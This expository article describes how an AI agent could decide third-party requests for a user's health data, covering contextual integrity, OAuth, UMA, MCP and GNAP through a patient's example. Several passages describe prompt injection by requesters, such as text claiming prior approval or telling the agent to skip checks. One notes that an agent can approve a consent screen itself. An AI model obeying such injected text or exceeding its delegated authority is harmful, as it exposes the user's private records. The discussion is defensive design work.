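# How an AI agent should decide third-party requests for its user's data

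## The request, the parties and the possible answers

Hospitals, banks, schools and apps hold records about people, and other parties regularly ask for them. For example, a new clinic may want a patient's notes from the old one, or a lender may want a borrower's payslips. Traditionally, the person answers the request herself, often by signing a form. If she has an AI agent, a program that acts on her behalf, the request can go to the agent instead, which then has to decide whether to release the data, how much of it, and on what terms. The problem draws on computer security, the law of consent and theories of privacy. It also requires predicting what the person would want, because the right answer largely depends on that.

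Suppose Maria has injured her knee. Her hospital file contains a knee scan report, the surgeon's notes, her bills, and records of treatment for depression some years earlier. Her agent receives three requests. A physiotherapist wants the scan report to plan Maria's exercises. Maria's health insurer wants the whole file before it pays for the physiotherapy. A stranger writes that she is Maria's sister, is worried, and would like to know what the doctors found.

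Most people would send the physiotherapist the report, be reluctant to give the insurer everything, and want to know much more about the sister. An agent needs a way to reach those answers, as well as sensible answers to requests unlike these three.

### The parties

Maria is the user. The data is about her, and the agent acts for her. The physiotherapist, the insurer and the supposed sister are requesters, and a requester can be a person or a piece of software. The hospital is the record holder, the service that stores the file and releases it only with proper authorization. The agent doesn't need a copy of the file. It can approve a request by granting a permission, which the requester presents to the hospital as a short-lived digital credential (an access token).

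AI developers use the word "principal" for the person an agent acts for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines principals as the people whose instructions Claude should heed and on whose behalf it works. Third parties are not principals, so Claude should consider their interests but is not bound by their instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's guide to how the models should behave, gives the example of two AI agents negotiating for different people. Claude owes the other side honesty and consideration but does not represent its interests. All three of Maria's requesters are third parties. Maria's agent should weigh the physiotherapist's need for the scan, but it does not have to obey her "please send it today."

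The company that builds or runs the agent can have interests that differ from Maria's. For example, an agent whose maker earns commission from insurers would be a poor judge of an insurer's request. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that such companies should owe users a legal duty of loyalty, because their interests can differ from a user's and the user cannot easily see what an agent weighed or which options it passed over.

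### How the agent reads a request

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. A chatbot uses such a model to return an answer and then waits. An agent, as Genasci Smith and colleagues describe it, uses the same kind of model to pursue a goal over many steps, calling other software, searching databases and remembering earlier sessions. Some agents pause for approval before each action and others run a whole task alone, depending on their design.

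The prompt is the text the model receives before it writes anything. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, describes the prompt as a list of messages, each labeled with its source: OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, the model, or a tool such as a web browser. Maria's standing instructions and the stranger's letter can therefore appear a few lines apart in the same prompt.

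A requester's message can influence the agent that reads it because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025). If the requester writes that Maria has already approved the release and that the agent should skip its checks, those words can shift the model's output much as Maria's own words would.

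Developers try to train this weakness away. OpenAI gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside such material as information about the situation. Both companies are describing intended behavior, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully behave as it describes.

### Two neighboring decisions

Maria's agent makes other decisions about her data that look similar, such as which data the agent itself may access. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of booking a flight, where the agent retrieves the traveler's details from storage and pays with her credit card. The worry is that she can neither see nor control what the agent accesses, and the obvious model for a remedy is a phone's permission system.

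The agent also decides what to volunteer while doing a task. If Maria tells it to move a meeting, it might tell her whole team that she has a physiotherapy session. *Capable but Careless* (2026) treats this as over-inclusion, in which the output contains more than the task requires. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) distinguishes three ways an agent can reveal too much: it gives too much detail, it reaches too wide an audience (for example, through a calendar entry or a group thread), or it leaves the fact out but gives enough context for the recipient to work it out.

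In both cases Maria set the task, so the agent can use it to decide what to share, and should withhold any data the booking does not need. With a third-party request, the requester chooses the timing, the wording and the amount of data, and Maria may have nothing under way that the release would help. The two situations can overlap. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) opens with a restaurant asking for a phone number while the agent is booking a table, so the outsider's request serves the user's own errand. The physiotherapist's request is similar if Maria's agent made the appointment. Deduction is a danger here too, because a list of Maria's past appointments with every diagnosis removed still shows that she saw a psychiatrist.

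### Four answers and two errors

The agent can grant the request as it stands, narrow it, ask Maria (which engineers call escalation), or refuse. Narrowing a request means approving less than the requester asked for or attaching limits. For example, the agent might give the insurer the scan report and the surgeon's bill, for use in this claim only.

Flemings and colleagues work with three of these (allow, deny and escalate) and leave out narrowing, which is often the best reply when part of a request is reasonable, as with the insurer's. Narrowing depends on how finely the record holder can divide its files. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) presents a document system for clinics and other organizations that attaches access labels to whole documents, so a page containing both a diagnosis and a billing code must be shared in full or withheld.

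The agent can wrongly grant a request, releasing what Maria would have withheld, or wrongly refuse one, withholding what she would have released. Thornton and colleagues, who judge decisions against an organization's written policy rather than a user's wishes, call the corresponding errors privacy violations and over-blocks, and count both as breaches of the norms that govern information. A wrong refusal can do harm, since a physiotherapist who never sees the scan may set the wrong exercises or send Maria for a second scan. But it is easier to undo than a wrong grant, because the physiotherapist can ask again tomorrow, while nobody can make the insurer's staff forget a file they have read. For cases where the user's wishes are unclear, OpenAI tells its models to keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low, which favors caution about release but doesn't make every refusal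 right.

Maria would soon tire of being asked about everything, even though that would avoid both errors in theory. Flemings and colleagues call this privacy fatigue, in which frequent interruptions make people disengage and their control over their data becomes ineffective. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations of trivial actions can train users to confirm automatically. If Maria did that, the agent would in effect be granting every request. The privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum (2025) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that systems that run on consent push decisions onto the people least able to assess the implications. Maria may know no better than her agent what an insurer could do with old psychiatric notes.

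The opposite extreme is one blanket rule, and each candidate fails on at least one of the three requests:

- "Never release medical data" turns away the physiotherapist.
- "Release medical data to health professionals" would give her the depression records along with the scan, and would give them to any other clinician who asked.
- "Share with family" lets in the stranger if nobody checks her claim, and perhaps should not let in a real sister.

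A rule that suits most people can still be wrong for Maria. Most diners will give a restaurant their phone number, as Flemings and colleagues point out, but someone who has refused such requests before may well do so again.

Thornton and colleagues make a serious argument for fixed rules. They hold that a language model should not decide who receives a document. Instead, an accountable person or body writes the policy in advance, and a simple program applies it without reading the text of the request, so clever phrasing cannot get more data released. This removes the weakness that the stranger's letter exploits. But the program also refuses whatever the policy does not clearly permit, so it would refuse the physiotherapist unless whoever wrote the policy had foreseen such a request. That foresight is a lot to require for an agent that serves one person and receives requests nobody planned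 for, though a few firm rules of this kind could set limits on a more flexible judgment.

### Contextual integrity

To judge requests more flexibly, an agent needs a description of each one that is detailed enough to distinguish the physiotherapist's request from the insurer's. Researchers usually base these descriptions on contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is the appropriate flow of information, rather than secrecy or control over facts about oneself. Under this theory, Maria loses no privacy when her surgeon reads her scan, because that flow is appropriate.

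A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social context, such as health care, family life, education or commerce. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, uses "norm" broadly. Norms can be written or unwritten, strict or approximate, part of the law or outside it, and they can vary between cultures. Law is an imperfect guide to what is appropriate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, give the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which can be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy.

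Five parameters describe a flow of information: the data subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes. Nissenbaum's examples include with consent, with notice, in confidence, under legal compulsion and for sale. Flemings and colleagues also include the purpose of the request here, which is convenient for an agent because a requester normally states one. Purpose may deserve its own parameter, since an insurer that obtains a file to settle a claim could later use it to set a premium. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter for use, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

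Two of Maria's requests look like this in the five-part form:

| Parameter | Physiotherapist | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Maria, a patient | Maria, a patient and policyholder |
| Sender | The hospital, on the agent's authority | The hospital, on the agent's authority |
| Recipient | The physiotherapist who is treating her knee | The company that insures her |
| Information type | The report of one knee scan | The complete hospital file |
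| Transmission principle | In confidence, to plan her treatment | To settle a claim for physiotherapy |

The physiotherapist's column describes an ordinary exchange within health care. In the insurer's column, the recipient and purpose are also ordinary, since insurers need evidence for claims. The problem is in the fourth row, because treatment for depression has no bearing on a bill for knee exercises. Most patients would approve the request if the insurer asked for only the scan report and the surgeon's bill instead of the complete hospital file.

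A single change can turn the answer to the physiotherapist's request from yes to no. The answer becomes no if she wants the report for an advertisement for her practice, if she asks for the depression records instead of the scan, or if the recipient is Maria's employer, who has no treatment to plan. The agent has to treat the recipient as a person in a particular role, since people have several. If the same physiotherapist also assesses claims for the insurer two days a week, she counts as a different recipient when she writes in that capacity. Sometimes one change leads to another. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) gives the example of a patient who describes her health problems to a doctor under a norm of confidentiality. If she tells a friend instead, the norm may become reciprocity, since friends expect to hear about each other's troubles.

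Nissenbaum requires a value for all five parameters because changing any one of them can reverse the judgment. The stranger's request doesn't meet this requirement, since the recipient is unknown until somebody verifies the identity she claims in her letter. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu hold that a missing parameter leaves the analysis inconclusive, and they criticize work on language models that reduces the theory to a single question, such as whether the data is sensitive. For example, Maria's scan report is sensitive, but the physiotherapist should still have it.

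Under the theory, a flow that breaches an established norm is presumed wrong but can still be defended. Nissenbaum asks who gains and loses, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether the flow serves the purposes of its context. Her medical example applies to the insurer's request. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which makes health care less effective. This is a reason not to release whole files, even if Maria does not mind.

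For Nissenbaum, contextual purposes can also justify some sharing with public health officials over a patient's objection. The theory therefore gives Maria's agent a way to write down a request and a reasonable first guess at the answer, but not an account of what she wants. She may want to share more or less than the guess would allow.

Researchers disagree about whether the theory can do even that much. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) surveys positions that range from revising the theory to discarding it, and points out that agents work across many contexts at once and that the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance. This objection is stronger for some exchanges than for others. Clinicians exchanged reports long before there were agents, so expectations about that are fairly settled. They are not settled for an insurer's software that asks a patient's software for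 a file at three in the morning and gets an answer within a second. The five parameters describe that exchange well, but there is no norm to compare it with, which is a good reason to ask Maria.

### The path of a request

A request passes through these stages in roughly this order:

1. A protocol, which is an agreed format for messages between computer systems, carries the request to the agent and will carry the answer back to the record holder.
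2. The agent needs authority to answer. Maria must have delegated the decision in a way that the law recognizes, or the hospital may be unable to rely on the reply.
3. The agent, or a service it trusts, checks who is asking and whether the stated purpose holds up.
4. The agent predicts what Maria would say, using her instructions and her past choices.
5. It weighs the chance and the cost of each error and grants, narrows, asks or refuses.

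A dishonest requester can interfere at several of these points, with a false identity, an invented purpose, text that steers the model, or a series of small requests that add up to the whole file. Developers can train the agent's judgment before it handles a real request. Afterwards, Maria or an auditor can check its decisions if it recorded what each requester asked for, how the agent answered and why.

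## How OAuth and UMA carry a request to a decision

When Maria's agent approves a request, the hospital needs proof of the approval before it releases anything. Many online services get such proof through OAuth, a protocol that gives software limited access to an account without handing over the password. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) gives everyday examples, such as signing in to one service with an account from another or letting an app read a calendar. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, issued OAuth 2.0 in 2012.

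OAuth works well when Maria herself connects an app to her record, but poorly when a physiotherapist asks for the scan while she is asleep. User-Managed Access (UMA), an extension of OAuth, adds the steps needed to handle a request from another person.

### Maria connects an app

Suppose Maria installs an app that plans knee exercises and wants to read her scan report. OAuth calls Maria the resource owner and the app the client. The hospital runs both a record server, which stores her file, and an authorization server, which checks who she is and issues access tokens. The most common sequence, the authorization code flow, goes like this:

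1. The app redirects Maria's browser to the hospital's authorization server. The web address carries the app's identifier, the scopes it wants, the address to return to, and a random value that the app will check later.
2. Maria logs in at the hospital, so the app never sees her password. A consent screen names the app and lists the scopes, and she approves or declines.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the app with a one-time code that expires quickly.
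4. The app sends the code straight to the authorization server, along with a secret that only the app holds, and receives an access token.
5. The app calls the record server, presents the token and asks for the scan report. The record server checks the token and returns the report.

The code keeps the token out of the browser, where other software or a stored history could expose it. A thief who copies the code can't exchange it for a token without the app's secret. The token needs protection too, because many access tokens are bearer tokens, which Flanagan compares to cash because whoever holds one can use it. An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

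The authorization server may also give the app a refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens later. This lets the app keep reading Maria's file for months without asking her again.

### What a scope can express

A scope is a short label, and the record holder decides what it means. *UMA Implementer's Guide* (Maler and Machulak, 2018) gives the example of FHIR, a standard interface for health records. At the time, FHIR had two scopes. "Read" covered reading and searching, and "write" covered creating, changing and deleting. With only those labels, a hospital can't give the app Maria's scan report without also giving it her depression records.

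The hospital could create a separate label for each kind of document, but the list would soon become too long for anyone to read. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this scope explosion and gives the example of a house with hundreds of smart devices, whose owner would face a consent screen with thousands of entries.

Finer labels also leave out conditions. A scope either applies or doesn't, and Chen and colleagues point out that it cannot express a limit on the amount of data, the rate of requests or the time of day. It cannot express a purpose either. Of the five parameters of contextual integrity, an OAuth grant covers four reasonably well: Maria is the data subject, the hospital is the sender, the app is the recipient, and the scope gives a rough information type. The grant leaves out the fifth, the transmission principle, so a token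 for Maria's scan looks the same whether the app will use the scan to plan her exercises or to sell her knee braces.

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, replaces the label with structured data. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a payment request that states the amount, the currency and the recipient. A hospital could define a similar format for records:

```json
{
  "type": "medical_record",
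  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "knee-scan-report",
  "purpose": "treatment_planning",
  "delete_after_days": 90
}
```

The hospital and the app would have to agree on what "purpose" and "delete_after_days" mean. Once they did, an agent could compare each field of the request with Maria's wishes and narrow the request by changing a value. The hospital still couldn't verify the purpose from this text or delete the report from the app's computers after 90 days.

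Chen and colleagues mainly criticize the extension for being static, because the client must know the details when it asks. An agent planning a picnic, for example, doesn't know the price of a park shelter until it has found one. This matters less for a requester like the physiotherapist, who knows she wants the scan report, than for the insurer, which may ask for the whole file partly because it cannot see which documents the file contains.

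### When somebody else asks

If the physiotherapist's clinic software starts the same flow, the hospital's login page opens for the physiotherapist, who has no login for Maria's record. Maria could give her the password, which would open the whole file, or download the report and email it. OAuth offers nothing better, because the person who approves access is also the person using the app. Chen and colleagues say the model assumes a user who is present and approves a fixed set of permissions in advance. A refresh token doesn't help, since it only extends access that Maria has already approved for a particular app.

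Maria's agent could act as the app, fetch the report and forward it. But then the agent would handle a copy of the data, and the hospital would log the agent instead of the physiotherapist as the recipient.

UMA avoids this by giving the other person a role of her own. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, approved UMA 2.0 in January 2018. *User-Managed Access (UMA) 2.0 Grant for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Maler, Machulak and Richer, 2018), the main specification, adds a "requesting party", who uses a client to seek access to somebody else's data. Maria, as the owner, can set her rules at any time, without waiting for a request, and the authorization server applies them when one arrives.

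### The physiotherapist's request under UMA

Maria first has to connect the hospital to an authorization server. *Federated Authorization for User-Managed Access (UMA) 2.0* (Maler, Machulak and colleagues, 2019), an optional second specification, allows this server to belong to a different organization and protect records at several hospitals. Maria approves the connection through ordinary OAuth, which gives the hospital a token for using the server on her behalf.

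The hospital then registers her documents. For each one, it sends a description with the available scopes, such as "view" or "download", and receives an identifier. The reply can also include a link to a page where Maria sets her rules for that document.

Registration limits every later decision because the hospital, not Maria, chooses how to divide her file. If it registers the whole file as one item with one scope, no authorization server can release the scan report alone. But more detailed registration can expose private information, since a document named "Psychiatric notes" reveals something about Maria to whoever runs the server. Maler and colleagues raise this risk for a patient who connects her health records to an authorization server in the cloud.

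With the scan report registered, the physiotherapist's request can proceed:

1. **First attempt.** Her software asks the hospital for the report without a token. The web address has to identify Maria, because there is no token to do so. An address like "/records/me" would not work, so somebody must have given the physiotherapist a more specific link.
2. **Permission ticket.** The hospital works out which permissions the request needs and asks the authorization server for a permission ticket, a one-time reference to them. It passes the ticket to her software with the authorization server's address.
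3. **Claims gathering.** Her software takes the ticket to the authorization server and asks for a token. It can attach claims, which are statements about the physiotherapist, such as her name or profession. The server can also send her to a web page to log in, answer questions or agree to terms.
4. **Assessment.** The authorization server compares the request and the claims with Maria's rules.
5. **Reply.** The server issues a token, asks for more information, refers the request to Maria or refuses.
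6. **Final call.** If the software has a token, it returns to the hospital and asks again. The hospital checks which permissions the token carries and releases the report. It may still refuse for reasons of its own.

A claim doesn't have to identify anyone. Maria's rule might accept any registered physiotherapist at a certain clinic, in which case the server needs proof of registration and employment but no name. Whether the server should accept such a claim depends on who issued it, which is part of the check on the requester. To avoid asking for the same claims again, the server can give the software a second token that represents those it has already collected. Maler and colleagues warn that malicious software could use this token to pass off one person as another.

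They also require the software to keep the access token from the physiotherapist herself, because in UMA the person using the app wants somebody else's data. In ordinary OAuth, the token is for the user's own data, so she has little reason to steal it.

### How the authorization server narrows a request

The assessment has a partly mathematical definition. For each document, let $T$ be the scopes in the permission ticket, $C$ the scopes for which the client software registered in advance, and $Q$ the extra scopes it asks for now. The requested scopes are

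$$R = T \cup (C \cap Q).$$

So the software can add to the ticket, but only with scopes for which it has already registered. If $P$ is the set of scopes whose conditions the requester satisfies, the scopes that the server may grant are

$$G = R \cap P.$$

Suppose the hospital has registered four documents: the scan report, the surgeon's notes, the bills and the depression records. The insurer's ticket covers "view" for all four, and its software requests nothing extra. Maria's rules let the insurer view the scan report and the bills, so $G$ contains "view" for those two documents and nothing for the others.

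The authorization server can now issue a token for the two documents or return an error. Maler and colleagues allow both because partial access may be useless to the requester. In their example, someone asks to edit a photo album, but the owner's rules let that person only view one photo, so a token for that may not help. The insurer, though, can probably settle the claim with a scan report and a bill.

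The possible replies correspond closely to the answers available to Maria's agent:

| Authorization server's reply | What follows | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A token with every permission requested | The hospital releases all the documents | Grant |
| A token with fewer permissions | The hospital releases some of the documents | Narrow |
| "Request submitted" | The requester's software checks back until Maria has decided | Ask Maria |
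| "Request denied" | The requester gets nothing | Refuse |
| "Need information" | The requester supplies more claims and tries again | No answer yet |

The "need information" reply suits the supposed sister, because nobody can judge her request until she proves who she is. The reply can list the missing claims or send her to a web page. A web page only works for a person with a browser, so if the requester is the insurer's automated system, the client software has to supply the claims.

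An UMA reply doesn't show the requester how the server narrowed the request. Maler and colleagues recommend leaving the scopes out of the reply, because each scope applies to a particular document and the client doesn't see which one. The insurer's software would receive a token without a list of what it opens, and the insurer would learn the limits when the hospital rejected the software's attempt to fetch the surgeon's notes. Maria's agent would need another way to explain the narrower grant or invite the insurer to justify a wider one.

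Refresh tokens can also weaken the agent's control. When client software uses one to replace an expired access token, the authorization server is not allowed to repeat the assessment. If Maria's injury heals and her agent changes the rule, the physiotherapist's software could keep its access until the server cancels the tokens. Maler and colleagues suggest that a server might cancel them as soon as the owner withdraws permission. For a single report, an easier precaution is to issue a short-lived access token without a refresh token.

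### The decision that UMA leaves open

Maler and colleagues specify the messages around the decision in detail, down to the error codes, but leave most of the decision to whoever builds the server. How Maria writes her rules is outside the scope of the specification, and so is how the authorization server represents and evaluates them, which can take "a simple or arbitrarily complex form". Under the second specification, the owner and the authorization server configure the rules together, but it doesn't define a language or a screen for doing so either.

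An authorization server can also use information from outside the claims process in its evaluation, such as Maria's calendar, which shows an appointment with the physiotherapist on Thursday, or her answers to earlier requests. An AI agent could therefore take part at three points.

The agent could write the rules in advance. Maria might tell it, "My physio can see anything about my knee," and the agent would turn this into conditions on particular documents. A simple program would then apply them. This approach would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the fixed policies that Thornton and colleagues defend.

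Alternatively, the agent could evaluate each request as it arrives. It could then consider an unusual purpose or an unfamiliar clinic, but it would also read text the requester supplied. The questionnaire in the claims step is an obvious place for a dishonest requester to insert instructions to the model. A server that uses an agent this way should at least restrict the agent's output to the documents and scopes in the ticket, so that a manipulated agent cannot release more than the requester asked for.

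The agent could also answer only the requests that the server refers to Maria because no fixed rule covers them. Fixed rules would handle the physiotherapist's requests. This option fits UMA with the fewest changes, since the requester's software is already built to wait and check back. But UMA defines the resource owner as a natural or legal person, and the agent is neither. Its answer would have to count as Maria's, and whether it can is partly a legal question.

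The third arrangement looks like the best starting point, because it exposes the model to fewer requests and lets Maria answer the ones her agent cannot settle. It still depends on well-written rules. Maler and colleagues warn about a server that starts with an empty rule, which requires no claims, and then accepts an empty set of claims as satisfying it. The builder might believe the server refuses everything by default when it actually admits everyone. An agent that writes rules could make the same mistake, so it should test each new rule with a request that contains no claims.

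The agent may decide on a condition that the token can't include. In UMA, a permission consists of a document, some scopes and optional start and end times. Maria's agent can let the insurer view the bill until Friday, but it cannot write "for this claim only" into the standard permission. It could require the insurer to accept that condition during claims gathering and refuse the token otherwise. The limit would then depend on the insurer keeping its promise, and Maler and colleagues advise the parties to settle their rights and duties by contract.

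Giving an agent its own authorization server can also reveal whose data a hospital holds. Anyone can make a first request without a token, and the hospital responds with the authorization server's address. If the server belongs to Maria alone, the address identifies her, so a stranger could learn that a particular record is hers without seeing any of it. A server shared by many users would reveal much less.

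### UMA's adoption

Public evidence that organizations use UMA is sparse. Kantara Initiative's *Specifications and Auxiliary Documents* records a contribution from Origo for the UK Pensions Dashboards Programme, a project to let people see their pensions in one place. UMA's working group accepted the contribution for consideration in December 2020. This shows that a national project was interested in UMA, but not that the dashboards run on it.

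Interest from the wider standards community also appears limited. Maler and colleagues submitted the second specification to the IETF in 2019, but the draft expired that August without becoming an IETF standard. In 2026, Chen and colleagues analyzed four OAuth extensions for AI agents, including Rich Authorization Requests and DPoP, but not UMA, even though it covers cases where the owner is absent.

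Complexity may be part of the explanation. In its 2018 announcement, Kantara Initiative promoted UMA 2.0 as simpler than its predecessor, closer to OAuth, and easier to implement and deploy. It also emphasized that data servers no longer needed a constant connection to an authorization service. These changes presumably addressed obstacles in the earlier version.

Version 2.0 still requires a lot from the record holder. The hospital has to register documents one at a time, use web addresses that identify the patient, and keep a long-lived credential to reach the authorization server while Maria is away. It may also have to rely on a server that another organization runs. A hospital has little reason to adopt version 2.0 early, because it does most of this work while Maria gets most of the benefit.

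### How AI agents connect today

AI agents already use OAuth, though mostly to reach their own users' data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. In July 2026, MCP's lead maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *The 2026-07-28 Specification*).

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* explains that MCP builds on OAuth 2.1, an updated version of OAuth. If the hospital offered an MCP server, Maria's agent would first read the server's public description to find its authorization server. Maria would then log in and approve the access, much as she did for the exercise app. If the agent later needed more access, it could request additional scopes without losing the earlier ones, a process called step-up authorization.

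An agent may connect to many independent servers, and a malicious authorization server might trick it into sending over a code that came from the hospital. The July 2026 version therefore requires the agent to check the issuer's name, when the reply includes one, before redeeming a code. The agent also can't reuse credentials from one authorization server at another. These protections depend on upgrades, and Dhamsania (2026) cautions in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may have fallen behind.

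An MCP server can also pause a call to ask for confirmation. It returns "input required", and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. This resembles escalation, but the question goes back to the software that made the call. If the physiotherapist's agent calls the hospital, that agent gets the question and Maria never sees it. UMA's "request submitted" reply sends the decision to the owner of the data, which is what a third-party request needs.

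Narrowing has a similar problem. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (September 2026) reported a feature that lets users refuse some of an application's permissions and accept the rest. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, introduced it with MCP in mind, because agents tend to request every permission they might need. However, the application's owner chooses which permissions are optional, so an insurer could mark all of them as required. Under UMA, the authorization server that applies Maria's rules can remove any permission.

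### What the 2026 drafts find missing

Engineers are proposing ways to adapt OAuth to agents. Most of the proposals are Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, and it has no formal standing until a working group adopts it. Flanagan reports that the OAuth Working Group spent part of September 2026 reconsidering long-standing assumptions, including how involved a human will be in a transaction.

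Chen and colleagues give the broadest list of gaps. In one of their 11 use cases, Alice asks her agent on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday she receives a request for permission to book a park and write to her calendar. She may have forgotten the picnic, and the request looks much like a phishing attempt. She wants to ask which park the agent chose and what it costs, but the consent screen only lets her grant or deny the request. OAuth has no standard way to attach the reason for a request, or to hold the request open while she asks about it.

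Maria would face a worse version of this problem because, unlike Alice, who started the task herself, she may know nothing about the insurer's request until her agent mentions it. UMA partly solves this, since "request submitted" holds the request open and "need information" lets the server question the requester. But UMA doesn't specify what Maria sees when the server refers a request to her. If a hospital and an agent wanted to show her the requester, the purpose and the documents, they would have to design that message themselves.

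None of the 11 use cases has an agent answering somebody else's request for its user's data. The closest is an insurance claim that passes through a chain of four agents, one of which checks the incident details in outside databases. Some of that data may describe people who never took part in the transaction. Chen and colleagues would require a record that identifies such access and names the authority that permits it. The record would help Maria find out later who had read her file, but it would not give her agent a chance to object first.

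*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting conditions on an agent's access by including a small program, written in the policy language Rego, in a Rich Authorization Request. In its example, an agent may add items to a shopping cart if the amount is at most $50. The user confirms a readable version of the rule, the authorization server signs a record of what she saw and how she confirmed it, and the record holder evaluates the rule on every call. A hospital could use the same method to release Maria's scan only to one clinic and only until the end of the month.

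In this framework, however, the agent asks for access on its user's behalf, as in ordinary OAuth. Liu and colleagues let one agent delegate a narrower permission to another, with signatures that record the transfer. Maria's agent might use this to give the physiotherapist's agent access to the scan. This would resemble a UMA grant, but the draft doesn't include UMA's earlier steps, in which the physiotherapist finds out where to ask and proves who she is.

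Another draft, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026), describes how an agent hosted on a large platform could obtain tokens without an administrator setting up each agent separately. It covers agents acting on their own behalf and excludes access on behalf of a person. The insurer's claims system might identify itself this way, but Maria's permission would have to come from elsewhere. Other protocols, including GNAP, AAuth and AuthZEN, address the missing permission exchange in different ways.

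In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. She asks why services want to identify agents and what that means for the people behind them. A hospital, for example, may want to know whether Maria or her agent approved a release. OAuth has no standard signal for this, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent can click "Approve" on a consent screen by itself. They recommend confirmations that software cannot fake, such as a fingerprint scan. That would stop an agent from exceeding its authority, but if the hospital required a fingerprint for every release, it would also shut out an agent that Maria had authorized to decide for her.

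## Protocols that let software answer for the user

UMA allows Maria's authorization server to belong to someone other than the hospital, but it doesn't specify who should run the server or how it should make decisions. Some designers have since proposed that the user pick a server to answer requests for her, and that an AI model make some of its decisions.

### A patient's own server

In *Powering the Physician-Patient Relationship with HIE of One Blockchain Health IT* (2016), Adrian Gropper, a doctor and health-technology entrepreneur, points out that neither doctors nor patients control the record systems that sit between them. Vendors sell these systems to large institutions, which have incentives to maximize their own growth. A hospital, for example, may gain little from making it easy to send Maria's scan to an independent physiotherapist.

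Gropper's project, HIE of One (short for "health information exchange of one"), gives the patient her own authorization server. The early software, *hieofone-as*, used UMA, and the patient had to install it on a web domain she had registered. In *HIE of ONE Personal UMA Authorization Server Project*, Gropper hoped to spread UMA with this free software and a simple appeal to agency law, the law of people who act for others.

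A later version, Trustee, no longer expects the patient to do everything herself. The project's slides, *Separation of Concerns*, describe these parts:

- The authorization server applies the patient's rules and never sees her records.
- A directory operator, which could be a patient community, provides hosting, technical help and a starting set of rules.
- NOSH, a health record system for a single patient, stores the data.

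A community of people with knee injuries could therefore give Maria a sensible first rule about physiotherapists. The record holder has less power than usual in this design. It may warn the patient about a requester's software but may not stop that software from registering.

According to HIE of One's *Privacy Policy*, Trustee's server issues credentials to people the patient has invited by email, or under a patient's policy linked to active accounts on Doximity, a professional network for clinicians. An invitation would give Maria's physiotherapist access, and the stranger would get nothing without one. But neither rule determines how much of the file an insurer should see.

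### Why Gropper moved to GNAP

In *Personal Digital Agent* (2023), Gropper extended the idea to shops, banks and other services. A customer would register with a service and tell it which agent represents her. Anyone who wanted access to her data would send that agent a request with a credential, a purpose and a signature. If the agent approved, the requester would receive a token to present to the service.

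Gropper contrasts this with a purchase in which Amazon handles search, reviews, warehousing and returns. With a personal agent, the customer could use a different company for each step, and the agent would give each company a token for its step. The proposed standard would also cover how the agent gets its policies, including from large language models.

Gropper planned to build this on GNAP, the Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol, which the IETF published in October 2024. GNAP does much the same job as OAuth but isn't an extension of it. OAuth normally requires a client to register with each authorization server before requesting access. With GNAP, the client can identify itself with a cryptographic key instead, so the software at a physiotherapy clinic could send a request to Maria's server without any earlier contact.

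Under GNAP, the clinic's first message would go straight to the server and list the access it wanted, and the server could reply in much the same ways as under UMA. GNAP also ties tokens to the client's key by default, as DPoP does for OAuth.

In *A Delegated Authorization standard for AI access control*, submitted to an Internet Architecture Board workshop on AI, Gropper (2024) argues that AI makes this kind of negotiation more necessary. Websites already use a robots.txt file to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. Gropper argues that a fixed file suits search because search has one implicit purpose, to create a public directory. AI can serve almost any purpose and can request private data, so the owner needs to decide "based on who's asking and for what purpose."

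GNAP only partly meets that need. Its standard request fields cover actions, locations and types of data, but not purpose, so the clinic and Maria's server would have to agree on an extra field. UMA already lets the user choose an independent server that collects claims about the requester. GNAP would help Maria mainly by making first contact easier with requesters her server doesn't know.

Gropper's 2023 timeline put the start of an IETF working group on personal agents in 2024, but in July 2024 he was still arguing for a standard. HIE of One adopted GNAP anyway, and its *Developer Info* now describes Trustee as a GNAP authorization server.

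### The person server in AAuth

Dick Hardt, the editor of the OAuth 2.0 standard, has proposed a new protocol for AI agents. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) gives each user a person server of her choice, which handles consent for her agents. Version 11, from September 2026, is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Hardt lists four implementations and rates them all exploratory.

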